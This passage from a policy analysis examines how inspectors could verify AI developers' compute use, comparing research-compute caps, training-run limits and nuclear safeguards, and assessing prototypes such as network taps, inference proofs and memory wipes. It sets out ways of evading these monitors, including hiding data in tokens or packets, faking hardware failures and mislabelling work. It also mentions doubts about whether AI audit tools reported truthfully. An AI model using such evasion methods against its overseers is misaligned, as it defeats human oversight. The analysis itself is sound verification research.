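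A developer's final training runs can shrink while its total development compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An inspector who measured only the final runs would have concluded that OpenAI's development was slowing down.

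### Why purpose is harder to audit than hours

An auditor can check compute hours against chips, meters and invoices, but evidence of what the compute was used for comes mostly from the developer, and two honest auditors can interpret it differently. Heim and colleagues thought that cloud companies could probably distinguish training from inference and measure the compute used, but would need access to a customer's code and data to establish what kind of data it had trained on or whether it had run a particular evaluation. For a compute budget, even the code may not show a job's purpose, because a researcher can run the same test to find out whether a model is dangerous or to choose the better of two training methods.

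Dean and Larsen try to limit disputes by counting compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities. But they define other research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, so a project with a small but real effect fits both definitions. They say the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use the exempt category for work that greatly improves capabilities. That seems right for a rule meant to slow research, though an auditor still has to judge how large the effects are.

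AI classifiers and staff would do the sorting, and each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the exempt research, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of that research by compute were really capabilities work, 30 draws would include at least some of it 96 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

With exempt research at 4 per cent of the fleet's compute, a tenth of it is only 0.4 per cent of the total. This is a powerful check if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough to expose a wrong label.

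The sample doesn't cover work that the company has logged as serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's second example, where the company has moved compute out of capabilities research, customers take 51 per cent of the total. If a tenth of that share were other work disguised as customer traffic, the company would be hiding about 5 per cent of all its compute. Lifland warns that a company could have its publicly available models do AI research and bring the results back inside, or use another company's models for its own research. In the second case, the computing doesn't appear in the developer's log at all. Some customers also have agreements that the company will keep no transcripts, so the auditor can't read what they asked for.

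Reading job records at scale is possible but difficult. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. That is 0.004% of a quarterly compute bill of $10 billion, which suggests that auditors could afford to read the records of suspicious projects. However, METR's team still had doubts about whether its AI tools had reported the agents' behaviour truthfully. An auditor who used AI to classify a developer's jobs would have the same problem, and the developer might also write its records to mislead the classifier.

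### An error of 6 per cent

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of VCAD too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They identify seven kinds of attack. Most target the logging of jobs, but two that especially worry them are misclassifying capabilities work and using external compute, partly because both can happen without deliberate deception. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under significant pressure to cheat, though the system is only a proposal and the estimate is not based on a record of audits.

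Misclassification and external compute could easily account for most of that error. In the example month, missing hours contributed about one percentage point and a wrong conversion ratio about another. Misclassification would explain the remaining four points if only about 8 per cent of the hours logged as serving customers in the second example were actually research. Better meters wouldn't correct the misclassification, because the number of hours would already be accurate.

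VCAD reports shares of total compute, so the natural reading of 6 per cent is six percentage points. The consequences would be much milder if it meant 6 per cent of the declared capabilities research. For a million H100s under the proposed 15 per cent cap, the two readings compare as follows:

| | Six percentage points of all compute | 6 per cent of declared research |
|---|---|---|
| Possible true share when a developer declares 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
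| Highest declaration that guarantees compliance | 9% | 14.2% |
| Chips that could do undeclared research | 60,000 | 9,000 |
| Undeclared FLOP in a year, at 40% utilization | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

On the first reading, a company could exceed its allowance by 40 per cent without the auditor being sure of it. The cap might still achieve most of its purpose. Larsen guesses that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower. If that guess also scales to smaller cuts, reducing research compute from 66 to 15 per cent would slow the explosion by a factor of about 3.2, and reducing it to 21 per cent would slow it by about 2.4. The same error is far more serious for a limit on training runs, since 60,000 H100s working together could complete a forbidden run in 48 days.

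The calculation takes the size of the fleet as given, but under this kind of cap a developer would also gain by exaggerating it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines the cap as a percentage of the compute used. A developer that devoted 160,000 of its million chips to capabilities research would be over the limit at 16 per cent. By adding about 67,000 broken or non-existent chips to the inventory and inventing customer work for them, it could lower that share to 15 per cent. The auditor therefore has to look for falsely listed chips as well as hidden ones.

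A percentage cap on research also allows more compute as the fleet grows. If a developer's fleet grew 3.3-fold in a year, in line with the world's stock, 15 per cent of the new fleet would equal almost half of the old one. A fixed budget in chip-hours would prevent that growth in research and remove the reason to report chips that don't exist, though the auditor would still have to decide which hours count as research.

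## Official cost estimates and the record of nuclear inspection

In September 2024 the US government estimated how much work companies would have to do to report their large training runs. The estimate gives a baseline for this simpler rule, but accounting for every job would take far more work.

### The US estimate for reporting large runs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require companies to notify it each quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including runs planned for the next six months. Companies would also have to report any cluster with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

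BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above these thresholds, and that the burden would be 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two weeks' work for one person every quarter. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) replied that the figure of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no figure of its own. As a trade body for technology companies, it had a reason to call the burden heavy, but some of its complaints were specific. It asked BIS for consistent guidance on measuring compute and for a list of activities that companies need not report, because the definition of training was unclear. BIS had defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning. A company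 would therefore have to decide which of its smaller jobs belonged to a large run.

The proposal for quarterly reports carried out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The figure of 5,000 hours was a forecast of the work, and CCIA's objection is a reason to think it was low.

These estimates are also a poor measure of the cost of tracking compute. BIS also planned to ask about cybersecurity, who held the model's parameters, and safety test results, so companies would have spent only part of the 333 hours measuring training runs. But the estimate leaves out the government's time, and the proposal relied on companies' answers without setting up inspections to check them.

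### What the hours leave out

Reconciling every job adds work that BIS had no need to count. In the example month based on Dean and Larsen's disclosure, a developer with a million H100-equivalents spent 461 million H100-hours on capabilities research. If the average research job used 10,000 H100-hours, that would be about 46,000 jobs. Suppose software matched 99 per cent of them to the chip records, and a person spent half an hour on each of the rest:

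46,100 × 0.01 × 0.5 hours ≈ 230 hours a month

That is about 2,800 hours a year, more than eight times BIS's average for a company's entire report. If the average job used only 1,000 H100-hours, the total would be nearly 28,000 hours, the work of about 14 full-time staff. Employing them would still be a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. The staff time needed to match records is therefore a weak argument against full accounting, unless the software performs much worse than this example assumes.

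Besides matching, the developer has to maintain its inventory, meters and idle-time records. Answering an auditor's questions about a project's purpose could cost more than any of these, because it takes up researchers' time.

A run limit requires much less matching. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicted that only a few companies would be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. It concluded that compliance would cost a small fraction as much as development. That frequency estimate may now be too low for a fixed threshold, since a million H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. But even if a developer did one such run every week and spent a full working day documenting each, the work would take only about 400 hours a year.

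### Accounting for plutonium

Staff hours say little about how accurate the finished account would be. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with this problem, because they have to check that nobody has diverted material from civilian plants to make weapons. For each part of a plant, the operator measures the stock at the beginning and end of a period, along with everything that entered or left. The inspectors use these figures to calculate a material balance:

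material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 650, ships 640 and ends with 106, then 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. They may have been stolen, they may be stuck in the pipes, or they may never have existed because the opening measurement was slightly too high. Even when no material has been taken, the difference is rarely exactly zero, and sometimes the plant appears to have gained material.

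Inspectors therefore compare the result with the error they expect from the measurements and with the significant quantity, which is roughly the smallest amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In July 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

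At a large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, ordinary measurement error can be much larger than a significant quantity. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a design capacity of about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. Take a standard error of 1 per cent of that throughput, a common benchmark for plants of this kind:

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

Eighty kilograms is ten significant quantities. The figure is calculated from the design of the Rokkasho plant and does not mean that this much material has gone missing there.

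To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, inspectors would have to accept any annual balance below about 132 kilograms, which is 1.645 standard errors. They would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached 263 kilograms, or about 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing had been stolen.

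Inspectors can do better by calculating the balance every month. A 1 per cent error on a month's throughput is just under 7 kilograms, so the sudden theft of 8 kilograms would raise an alarm about a third of the time. But the plant would have to measure its stock twelve times a year, and with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate each time, an honest plant would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also take less than a kilogram a month, which inspectors could catch only by adding up the monthly balances. The error in the annual total would be 23 kilograms if the monthly errors were independent, but 80 kilograms again if one badly calibrated instrument caused them all.

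The balance alone is not enough at this scale, so inspectors also use seals and cameras to check that material stays where the operator put it. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). An inspector of AI compute could likewise use physical checks to guard against thefts of computing time too small to show up in the ledger.

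An error of 1 per cent is less serious for a developer with a million H100s, because it equals little more than one forbidden run a year. But if the fleet grew in line with the world's stock, the error would reach ten forbidden runs in less than two years, matching the ten significant quantities at the Rokkasho plutonium plant. With an error nearer to Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent, full accounting could reach about that level even sooner.

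### Two inspection budgets

The IAEA has to account for nuclear material wherever countries have agreed to inspection. The preparatory body for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) looks only for nuclear explosions, using a worldwide network of sensors. Accounting for all of a developer's compute resembles the IAEA's work, which involves looking for missing amounts. Detecting only large training runs is closer to the CTBTO's search for single large events.

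| | IAEA safeguards | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | €171.4 million | $80.6 million plus €58.7 million |
| What it covers | More than 1,300 facilities and other locations | The whole planet, from a planned 337 monitoring facilities |
| Size of violation it aims to detect | 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | An explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT |

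The first budget, from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), allocates €150.1 million of the total to carrying out safeguards. Capital spending and work that still needs outside funding would bring the total to €223.7 million. The second budget, from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), totals $139.3 million at the notional rate of one dollar to one euro that both bodies use in their budgets.

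On those figures, the accounting programme costs only about a quarter more than the detection network. The real gap is probably wider, because the CTBTO's figure covers the whole organisation, and a third of its staff work outside verification. Even so, the two budgets don't show that detecting large events is cheap. The CTBTO's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.15 billion at budgetary exchange rates (CTBTO, 2025).

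The two systems differ more clearly in what makes their costs grow. A new reactor gives the IAEA another site to inspect but doesn't require the CTBTO to add sensors. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the IAEA counted more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024. Across 1,300 locations, inspection averages about 11 days and €130,000 a year per location, though these averages combine figures from different years and include sites that need very little attention.

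The CTBTO spends its money mainly on keeping its network working, however few explosions there are. Countries have carried out nuclear tests on only ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature in 1996 (CTBTO, 2026), but in 2025 alone more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support, and the organisation worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment.

Member states held both budgets flat for 2026. The IAEA therefore gave up a planned 3.8 per cent increase for inflation while the amount of material under inspection was at a record high. The regular budget still pays for inspections, but improvements increasingly depend on voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The budget of an AI inspectorate that had to account for every chip could fall behind its workload much sooner, because the world's stock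 of AI compute is more than tripling each year.

Neither budget covers the full cost of verification. Plant operators keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and countries that host the CTBTO's auxiliary seismic stations are responsible for the stations' running costs. An AI inspectorate's budget would likewise leave out the cost of most of the work that developers have to do.

### Explosions below the detection limit

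The CTBTO's network uses seismic sensors, underwater microphones, detectors for very low-frequency sound and samplers for radioactive particles and gases. It detected all six tests that North Korea declared. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) gives the network's detection limit as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Rudaw quotes Floyd as saying the organisation is "way less confident" about smaller explosions.

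Floyd issued the statement after reports of a possible test on 22 June 2020 with a yield in the hundreds of tonnes. The network detected no event that looked like a nuclear test at that time, and later analysis did not change this. But the lack of a signal is weak evidence against an explosion below the detection limit. The treaty provides other ways to investigate small explosions, including on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it.

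A limit on run size has a similar gap. An inspector who looks only for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP can learn little about a suspicious project a tenth of that size, and would need the authority to inspect particular sites more closely. But the gap does less harm under a run limit, because smaller runs are legal, whereas the test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size.

### Where the comparison fails

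These two bodies illustrate two kinds of task, but their budgets do not predict what AI inspection would cost. The comparison with plutonium overstates the difficulty of counting chips. The error at Rokkasho arises because operators have to measure plutonium in liquids and powders. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so inspectors can count the ones they find without measurement error. Chips also come from fewer suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control.

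For the use of chips, the comparison is too optimistic. When a plant can't account for some plutonium, the operator can stop work, clean out the pipes and measure the stock again. Compute leaves no material to weigh afterwards. The balance for a developer has no closing stock:

unaccounted chip-hours = available chip-hours − hours in verified jobs − verified idle hours

Someone has to record each of these terms at the time. If a meter fails in March, an inspector who arrives in June can't take the missing readings. Rerunning a declared job can confirm that it produces the declared result, but can't show what the other chips were doing.

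The significant quantity also has no fixed equivalent in AI. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. A compute budget has no natural starting point, so the regulator has to choose how much hidden research is too much. A developer can also copy a secretly trained model as often as it likes, whereas a thief needs more plutonium for each additional bomb.

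Large-run detection is harder than the comparison with the test ban suggests. The CTBTO can detect a nuclear test without the consent of the country that carried it out because sound and shock waves from the explosion cross borders, but a training run gives off no such signal. A satellite can find a large data centre, but an inspector needs on-site sensors or access to the site's records to learn whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Large-run detection therefore requires some of the same access as nuclear accounting, although at fewer sites.

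### What makes each task more expensive

The five main sources of cost grow at different rates under the two rules:

| Cost driver | Limit on run size | Full compute accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Grows with the number of sites that could host a forbidden run, alone or together | Grows with every site the developer uses, including small and rented ones |
| Devices | Random checks grow in proportion to the fleet: about 92 for a million chips and 930 for 10 million | The list covers every chip, and random checks grow with the square of the fleet if the error in FLOP has to stay the same |
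| Jobs | Grows with the number of very large jobs, plus smaller ones that could be parts of a single run | Grows with all jobs, especially those that software can't match or classify |
| Alarms | Inspectors can ignore alarms that involve only a few chips | Small jobs count, so alarms grow with the number of chips monitored |
| Visits | Large sites, and others after a serious alarm | Repeated visits to all sites, to check inventories and meters |

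Equipment adds to the cost of both. Baker and colleagues expect monitoring chips with external sensors to require manufacturing and installing the sensors, and probably building separate secure clusters to analyse declared jobs. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews would need less preparation, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal they were. These methods are probably better suited to enforcing a run limit than to accounting for all compute, because a secret run on 32,000 chips is hard to organise without many people knowing, while one manager might be able to mislabel a research project.

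Some of these costs, such as the servers for checking where chips are, have at least a rough price. But the official figure of 5,000 hours gives no estimate for several quantities that a government would need before it could compare the two rules on cost:

- the number of jobs a large developer runs, and the share that software can match without help
- the time it takes to investigate one alarm
- the number and length of visits each data centre would need
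- the extra computing required to prove that a job ran as declared
- the hours researchers would spend explaining the purpose of their work

A developer could supply the number of jobs almost immediately, because its scheduling software already records them. Measuring the rest would require a trial at a working data centre, preferably one large enough to produce the ordinary breakdowns and mislabelled jobs that a laboratory test leaves out.

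## Prototypes for checking compute without exposing secrets

A developer that opens its data centres to inspectors gives up secrets as well as staff time. To enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, an inspector mainly needs the size, timing and location of a few large runs. Competitors would like to know these, because a large run may mean that a new model is coming, but Epoch AI already publishes estimates for some runs. Full compute accounting exposes much more:

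| Evidence | Limit on run size | Full compute accounting | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories and invoices | Sites that could host a large run | Every site | Fleet size, suppliers and prices |
| Job records | Large jobs and possible pieces of them | All jobs | Research priorities |
| Code and data | A few disputed runs | Any experiment whose purpose is in doubt | Unpublished methods |
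| Customer traffic | Rarely needed | A sample, to show that it isn't disguised research | Who the customers are and what they ask |

In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The assessment was about the speed of research, which a budget for model development is meant to control. A report on whether any run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP would probably have needed fewer redactions.

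### Fingerprints first, records later

Anthropic let METR read evidence that it withheld from the public. Several designs from 2026 would keep the raw records from the inspector too. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that the developer and the inspector work for rival governments that have first-rate hackers.

The design relies on hashes, the short codes that identify a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate its hash, but nobody can run the calculation backwards, and even a small change to the data gives a different hash. Once a developer has handed over a hash, it can't replace the record with a cleaner one. The check has five steps:

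1. The developer isolates a group of chips so that everything they send or receive crosses a monitored link.
2. A device on the link, called a network tap, calculates a hash for each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter in the cable gives the developer an identical copy, so it can check that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the traffic itself, and lists which job each batch of hashes came from.
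4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The developer has to bring the matching traffic into a sealed computing facility inside its own data centre.
5. Computers in the facility recalculate the hashes, rerun the job and check that the rule allowed it. They release only a result in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

The facility contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one from a third party. No result leaves the facility unless the sets agree on it. An inspector's computer could still leak one bit of information through a deliberate failure, so the developer and inspector would also agree on how many faults to tolerate.

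If the developer can't produce a record, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the mismatch needs investigating, because the cause could be a lie or a technical fault. Since a developer that cheated would blame a fault, Cankaya wants both sides to test the system first and learn how often faults occur on their own.

As in the search for missing chips, about 300 random checks would probably be enough to expose a developer that falsified 1 per cent of the batches. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

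For inference, the isolated group can be as small as a few hundred chips, since little besides prompts and answers has to leave it. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the inspector would have to isolate the whole cluster or tap the fast links inside it. Cankaya's overview lists tapping those links as an open engineering problem.

Like Scher and Thiergart's pods, small groups suit a limit on run size better than a compute budget. An experiment on 200 chips fits inside one group, so the tap records the data entering and leaving the group but none of the work inside it.

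### What could still get past the tap

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the device on the link. A developer could hide messages in unused parts of network packets or in the gaps between packets, so the device rewrites the unused parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The test results so far are limited. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They point out that other groups have built the main components at much higher speeds, and that many devices could share the work. A small hardware demonstration should cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, and seems well worth funding because the design has not been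 tested in hardware.

A harder problem is that a developer could hide data in the model's answers. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so a rerun doesn't always choose exactly the same words. If the inspector accepts small differences, a developer can use them as a code. Cankaya and colleagues put the room for this at about 0.1 bits per token, which adds up quickly on a large fleet:

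200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a developer could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip serves answers at full speed and the developer controls all of them. Software that always adds numbers in the same order would close most of the gap, and DeepSeek has published such software for one of its large models.

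A proposal at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, makes this leftover capacity the thing to limit. The inspector picks an output at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. In information theory, if the computation gave a token probability p, then

unexplained bits = −log₂ p

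A token that the computation predicts with certainty cannot carry a message. A token predicted with 93 per cent probability can carry about 0.1 bits, and one predicted with 50 per cent probability can carry one bit. The developer could rerun the computation inside the inspector's enclosure, the inspector could rerun it inside the developer's, or a cryptographic proof could replace the rerun. The proposal includes a rough plan for a prototype.

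Limiting the data that leaves the building works much better against stolen or secretly trained models than against secret experiments. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, while an experiment's result can be a single bit, such as whether a new method beat the old one. Even a developer with no other channel could leak information by faking hardware failures at the normal rate and choosing when each one cuts off an answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this would carry about 1,000 bits a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that rate, sending the model would take millions of years, but the developer could send about a thousand yes-or-no results in a day.

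A secretly trained model could also stay inside the data centre, do research there and send out only short findings. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device blocks the export of results but doesn't directly prevent hidden work. They would add checks on how busy the chips were, but these would again rely on the error-prone power sensors.

The inspector could misuse the hashes too. If each hash covers a single token, an inspector can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or calculating each hash over about 100 packets, which makes guessing impractical.

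### Proving one answer in a million

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It could replace the sealed facility, because the developer would prove that a permitted model gave an answer without showing anyone the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

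The developer first publishes a hash-like commitment to the model's parameters, then attaches a proof to each answer. Anthropic and its collaborators tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, only one other system had proved this model's output, and it took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens.

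Anthropic says FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives about 72 times across all runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites 71 to 93 times and specifies that the comparison is with prefill, in which a model reads a whole text in one pass. Writing an answer token by token usually takes more GPU time than reading it, so the true multiple is probably lower for long answers.

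No developer would multiply its serving costs by 70, but an inspector needs proofs only for a random sample:

| Share of answers checked | Extra compute with FlashProve | Extra compute with simple reruns |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7,000–9,500% | About 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 70–95% | About 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7–0.95% | About 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 0.01% | About 0.0001% |

For a large company, even the last row would be a huge sample. Suppose a developer falsifies one answer in a million, and the inspector wants a 95 per cent chance of catching it. That takes about 3 million proofs. With 1,024 tokens in each request, the work comes to

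3,000,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 7,800 H100-hours

A developer with a million H100s has 720 million H100-hours in a 30-day month, so the proofs would use about 0.001 per cent of its compute. A larger model or much longer conversations could raise this a hundredfold, to about 0.1 per cent. The large amount of compute each proof needs is therefore a weak objection to using proofs for inspection. However, the inspector has to choose the sample after the developer has sent its answers, and the developer has to keep whatever it needs to build the proofs.

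A more serious limitation is that a proof doesn't show what all the chips were doing. Song writes of FlashProve-Next that the statement is about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed ...". A developer could answer every challenge correctly while a fifth of its fleet did something else. To convert proven answers into chip-hours, the inspector again has to assume a utilization figure, and any error in that figure carries over into the estimate.

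An honest developer may also sometimes be unable to prove an answer it really gave. FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while real services use rounded decimals, and Song argues that the two versions' results diverge on long texts. FlashProve-Next instead checks the arithmetic the service actually used, at randomly chosen points in each answer. It is less developed, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

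The default settings of FlashProve-Next would also be far too loose for a compute budget. They let a provider skip just under half of the computation behind every answer, because Song aims to catch companies that swap in a cheaper model. In the example ledger based on Dean and Larsen's disclosure, serving customers took 19 per cent of the fleet, so skipping just under half of that work would free more than 9 per cent of the fleet for secret research. If the inspector let the provider skip only a tenth, less than 2 per cent of the fleet would be free, but each proof would need 6.6 times as many checks and roughly 6.6 times the resources.

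Some proofs are not zero-knowledge and reveal a little about the model each time. *Sable* (2026), another system for proving inference, is meant for open models, because about 20,000 proofs of its kind would leak a closed model's parameters. A sample of 3 million proofs would far exceed that limit, although at 300 proofs a month it would take more than five years to reach it.

All of these systems produce proofs about inference. Proofs about training would help more with a limit on training runs. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions two groups, at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, that have discussed proving how much compute a training run used.

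### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run has to store its updated parameters between steps. If an inspector could make the developer periodically erase a machine's memory and prove that it had done so, the run would lose its progress.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes first experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design. The machine fills its memory with numbers that it calculates from a starting value supplied by the inspector. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations, with a deadline too short for the machine to recalculate them. If the answers are right and on time, the numbers must really be in memory, which leaves no room for anything else.

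The team tested this on H200s and estimated that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them. Nobody has timed a full wipe. The team got the 24-hour estimate by filling a single one-terabyte drive in about 95 minutes and scaling that up to 15 terabytes. Writing to several drives at once might be much faster. samdorey expects less than one gigabyte to escape the wipe if the machine runs a minimal operating system, though the team still has to deal with the chips' drivers and with memory in network switches.

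Whether wiping is practical depends on the disks. A 43-minute wipe every week would take up 0.4 per cent of a machine's time, while a 24-hour wipe would take up 14 per cent, equivalent to losing 140,000 chips from a fleet of a million. Moving the disks out of the trays would avoid most of that lost time, provided the inspector could monitor the link to them.

Weekly wipes would do a lot to stop a slow secret run, which might take 90 days and would have to last through a dozen wipes. A million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, but the developer would still have to get the model past the tap before the next wipe. Wipes would hardly hinder short experiments, because a two-day test can finish between them and its result is small enough to hide in a faked failure.

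### Records that customers want deleted

Commit-and-challenge checks require the developer to keep its traffic, but some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, which promise that the AI company won't store their requests or the model's answers. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that offer these contracts. If the inspector picks a hash from such a customer's traffic, the developer can't produce the data behind it and fails the check even if it hasn't cheated.

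Storage is cheap enough not to be an obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs about 0.01 per cent as much as processing it. Cankaya and colleagues give a higher estimate of about €22.5 million to keep a year of output from 100,000 chips, but that is still under 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Their estimate deliberately assumes inefficient storage, with every token in its own packet and about 200 bytes of packaging.

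Exempting these customers would leave a large gap. If a quarter of the customer traffic in the example ledger came under such contracts, the inspector couldn't re-examine the work of nearly 5 per cent of the fleet. Under a budget, the developer could hide research in this gap by labelling it as private customer traffic. The gap matters less under a run limit, because the developer could serve these customers from small groups of chips that can't take part in a large run, and the inspector could then ignore the content.

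Customers could do some of the checking, because they have their own copies of the request and the answer. A customer could ask for a proof of a few random answers within minutes, and the developer could delete everything else. This wouldn't expose invented customers, since a developer that invents a customer also controls whether that customer complains. The inspector would still need to confirm from payments and contracts that the customers exist.

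Customers also have little evidence that companies keep their zero-retention promises. Kang describes a November 2026 investigation in which the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several AI providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then removed 125 of their services from its zero-retention list. A rule requiring storage would therefore take away a protection that some customers don't actually get, but a hospital or law firm might still refuse to have its requests stored.

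### Using a trusted auditor instead

The simpler alternative is to let a trusted auditor read the raw records and publish only totals. This requires no network taps or new cryptography, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that a developer will sometimes agree to it. The auditor can also question researchers and follow up anything odd. That matters most for a budget on capabilities research, because rerunning an experiment doesn't reveal its purpose. Cankaya would have AI programs inside the sealed facility judge what jobs are for, but those programs could be fooled, as METR feared its own AI tools had been.

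The weakness is that an auditor who has seen a developer's best training methods will remember them at the next job, perhaps at a competitor. The public also has to trust the auditor's totals, even if the developer chose the auditor or decided what to redact.

For a rule within one country, a trusted auditor looks like the better choice. A government can license auditors, bar them from working for competitors, prosecute those who leak, and punish developers who lie to them. It could also borrow the cheapest part of the commit-and-challenge design by having the developer send the regulator a hash of its job log every day. The developer then couldn't rewrite the log without being detected after learning which projects the auditor had picked. This would need almost no new equipment and reveal almost nothing.

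Rival states have no court that both accept, and each would suspect the other's auditors of spying. Some form of commit-and-challenge check may be the only way to inspect chip use that both would accept, though nobody has yet tested a complete system. It would suit a ban on large secret training runs, or a promise that certain chips only serve approved models, much better than a budget for research compute. To enforce a research budget, each side would have to let the other judge what its experiments are for, which would expose the secrets it least wants to share.

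## What laws and proposed agreements ask inspectors to check

The European Union and California use the amount of compute used to train a single model to decide which developers have extra duties. Neither requires a developer to account for all its compute or explain what its experiments are for, and neither forbids a model for being too large.

### The thresholds in force

Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to the public. Its provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The threshold is now low for the largest developers, since a million H100s at 40 per cent utilization perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours.

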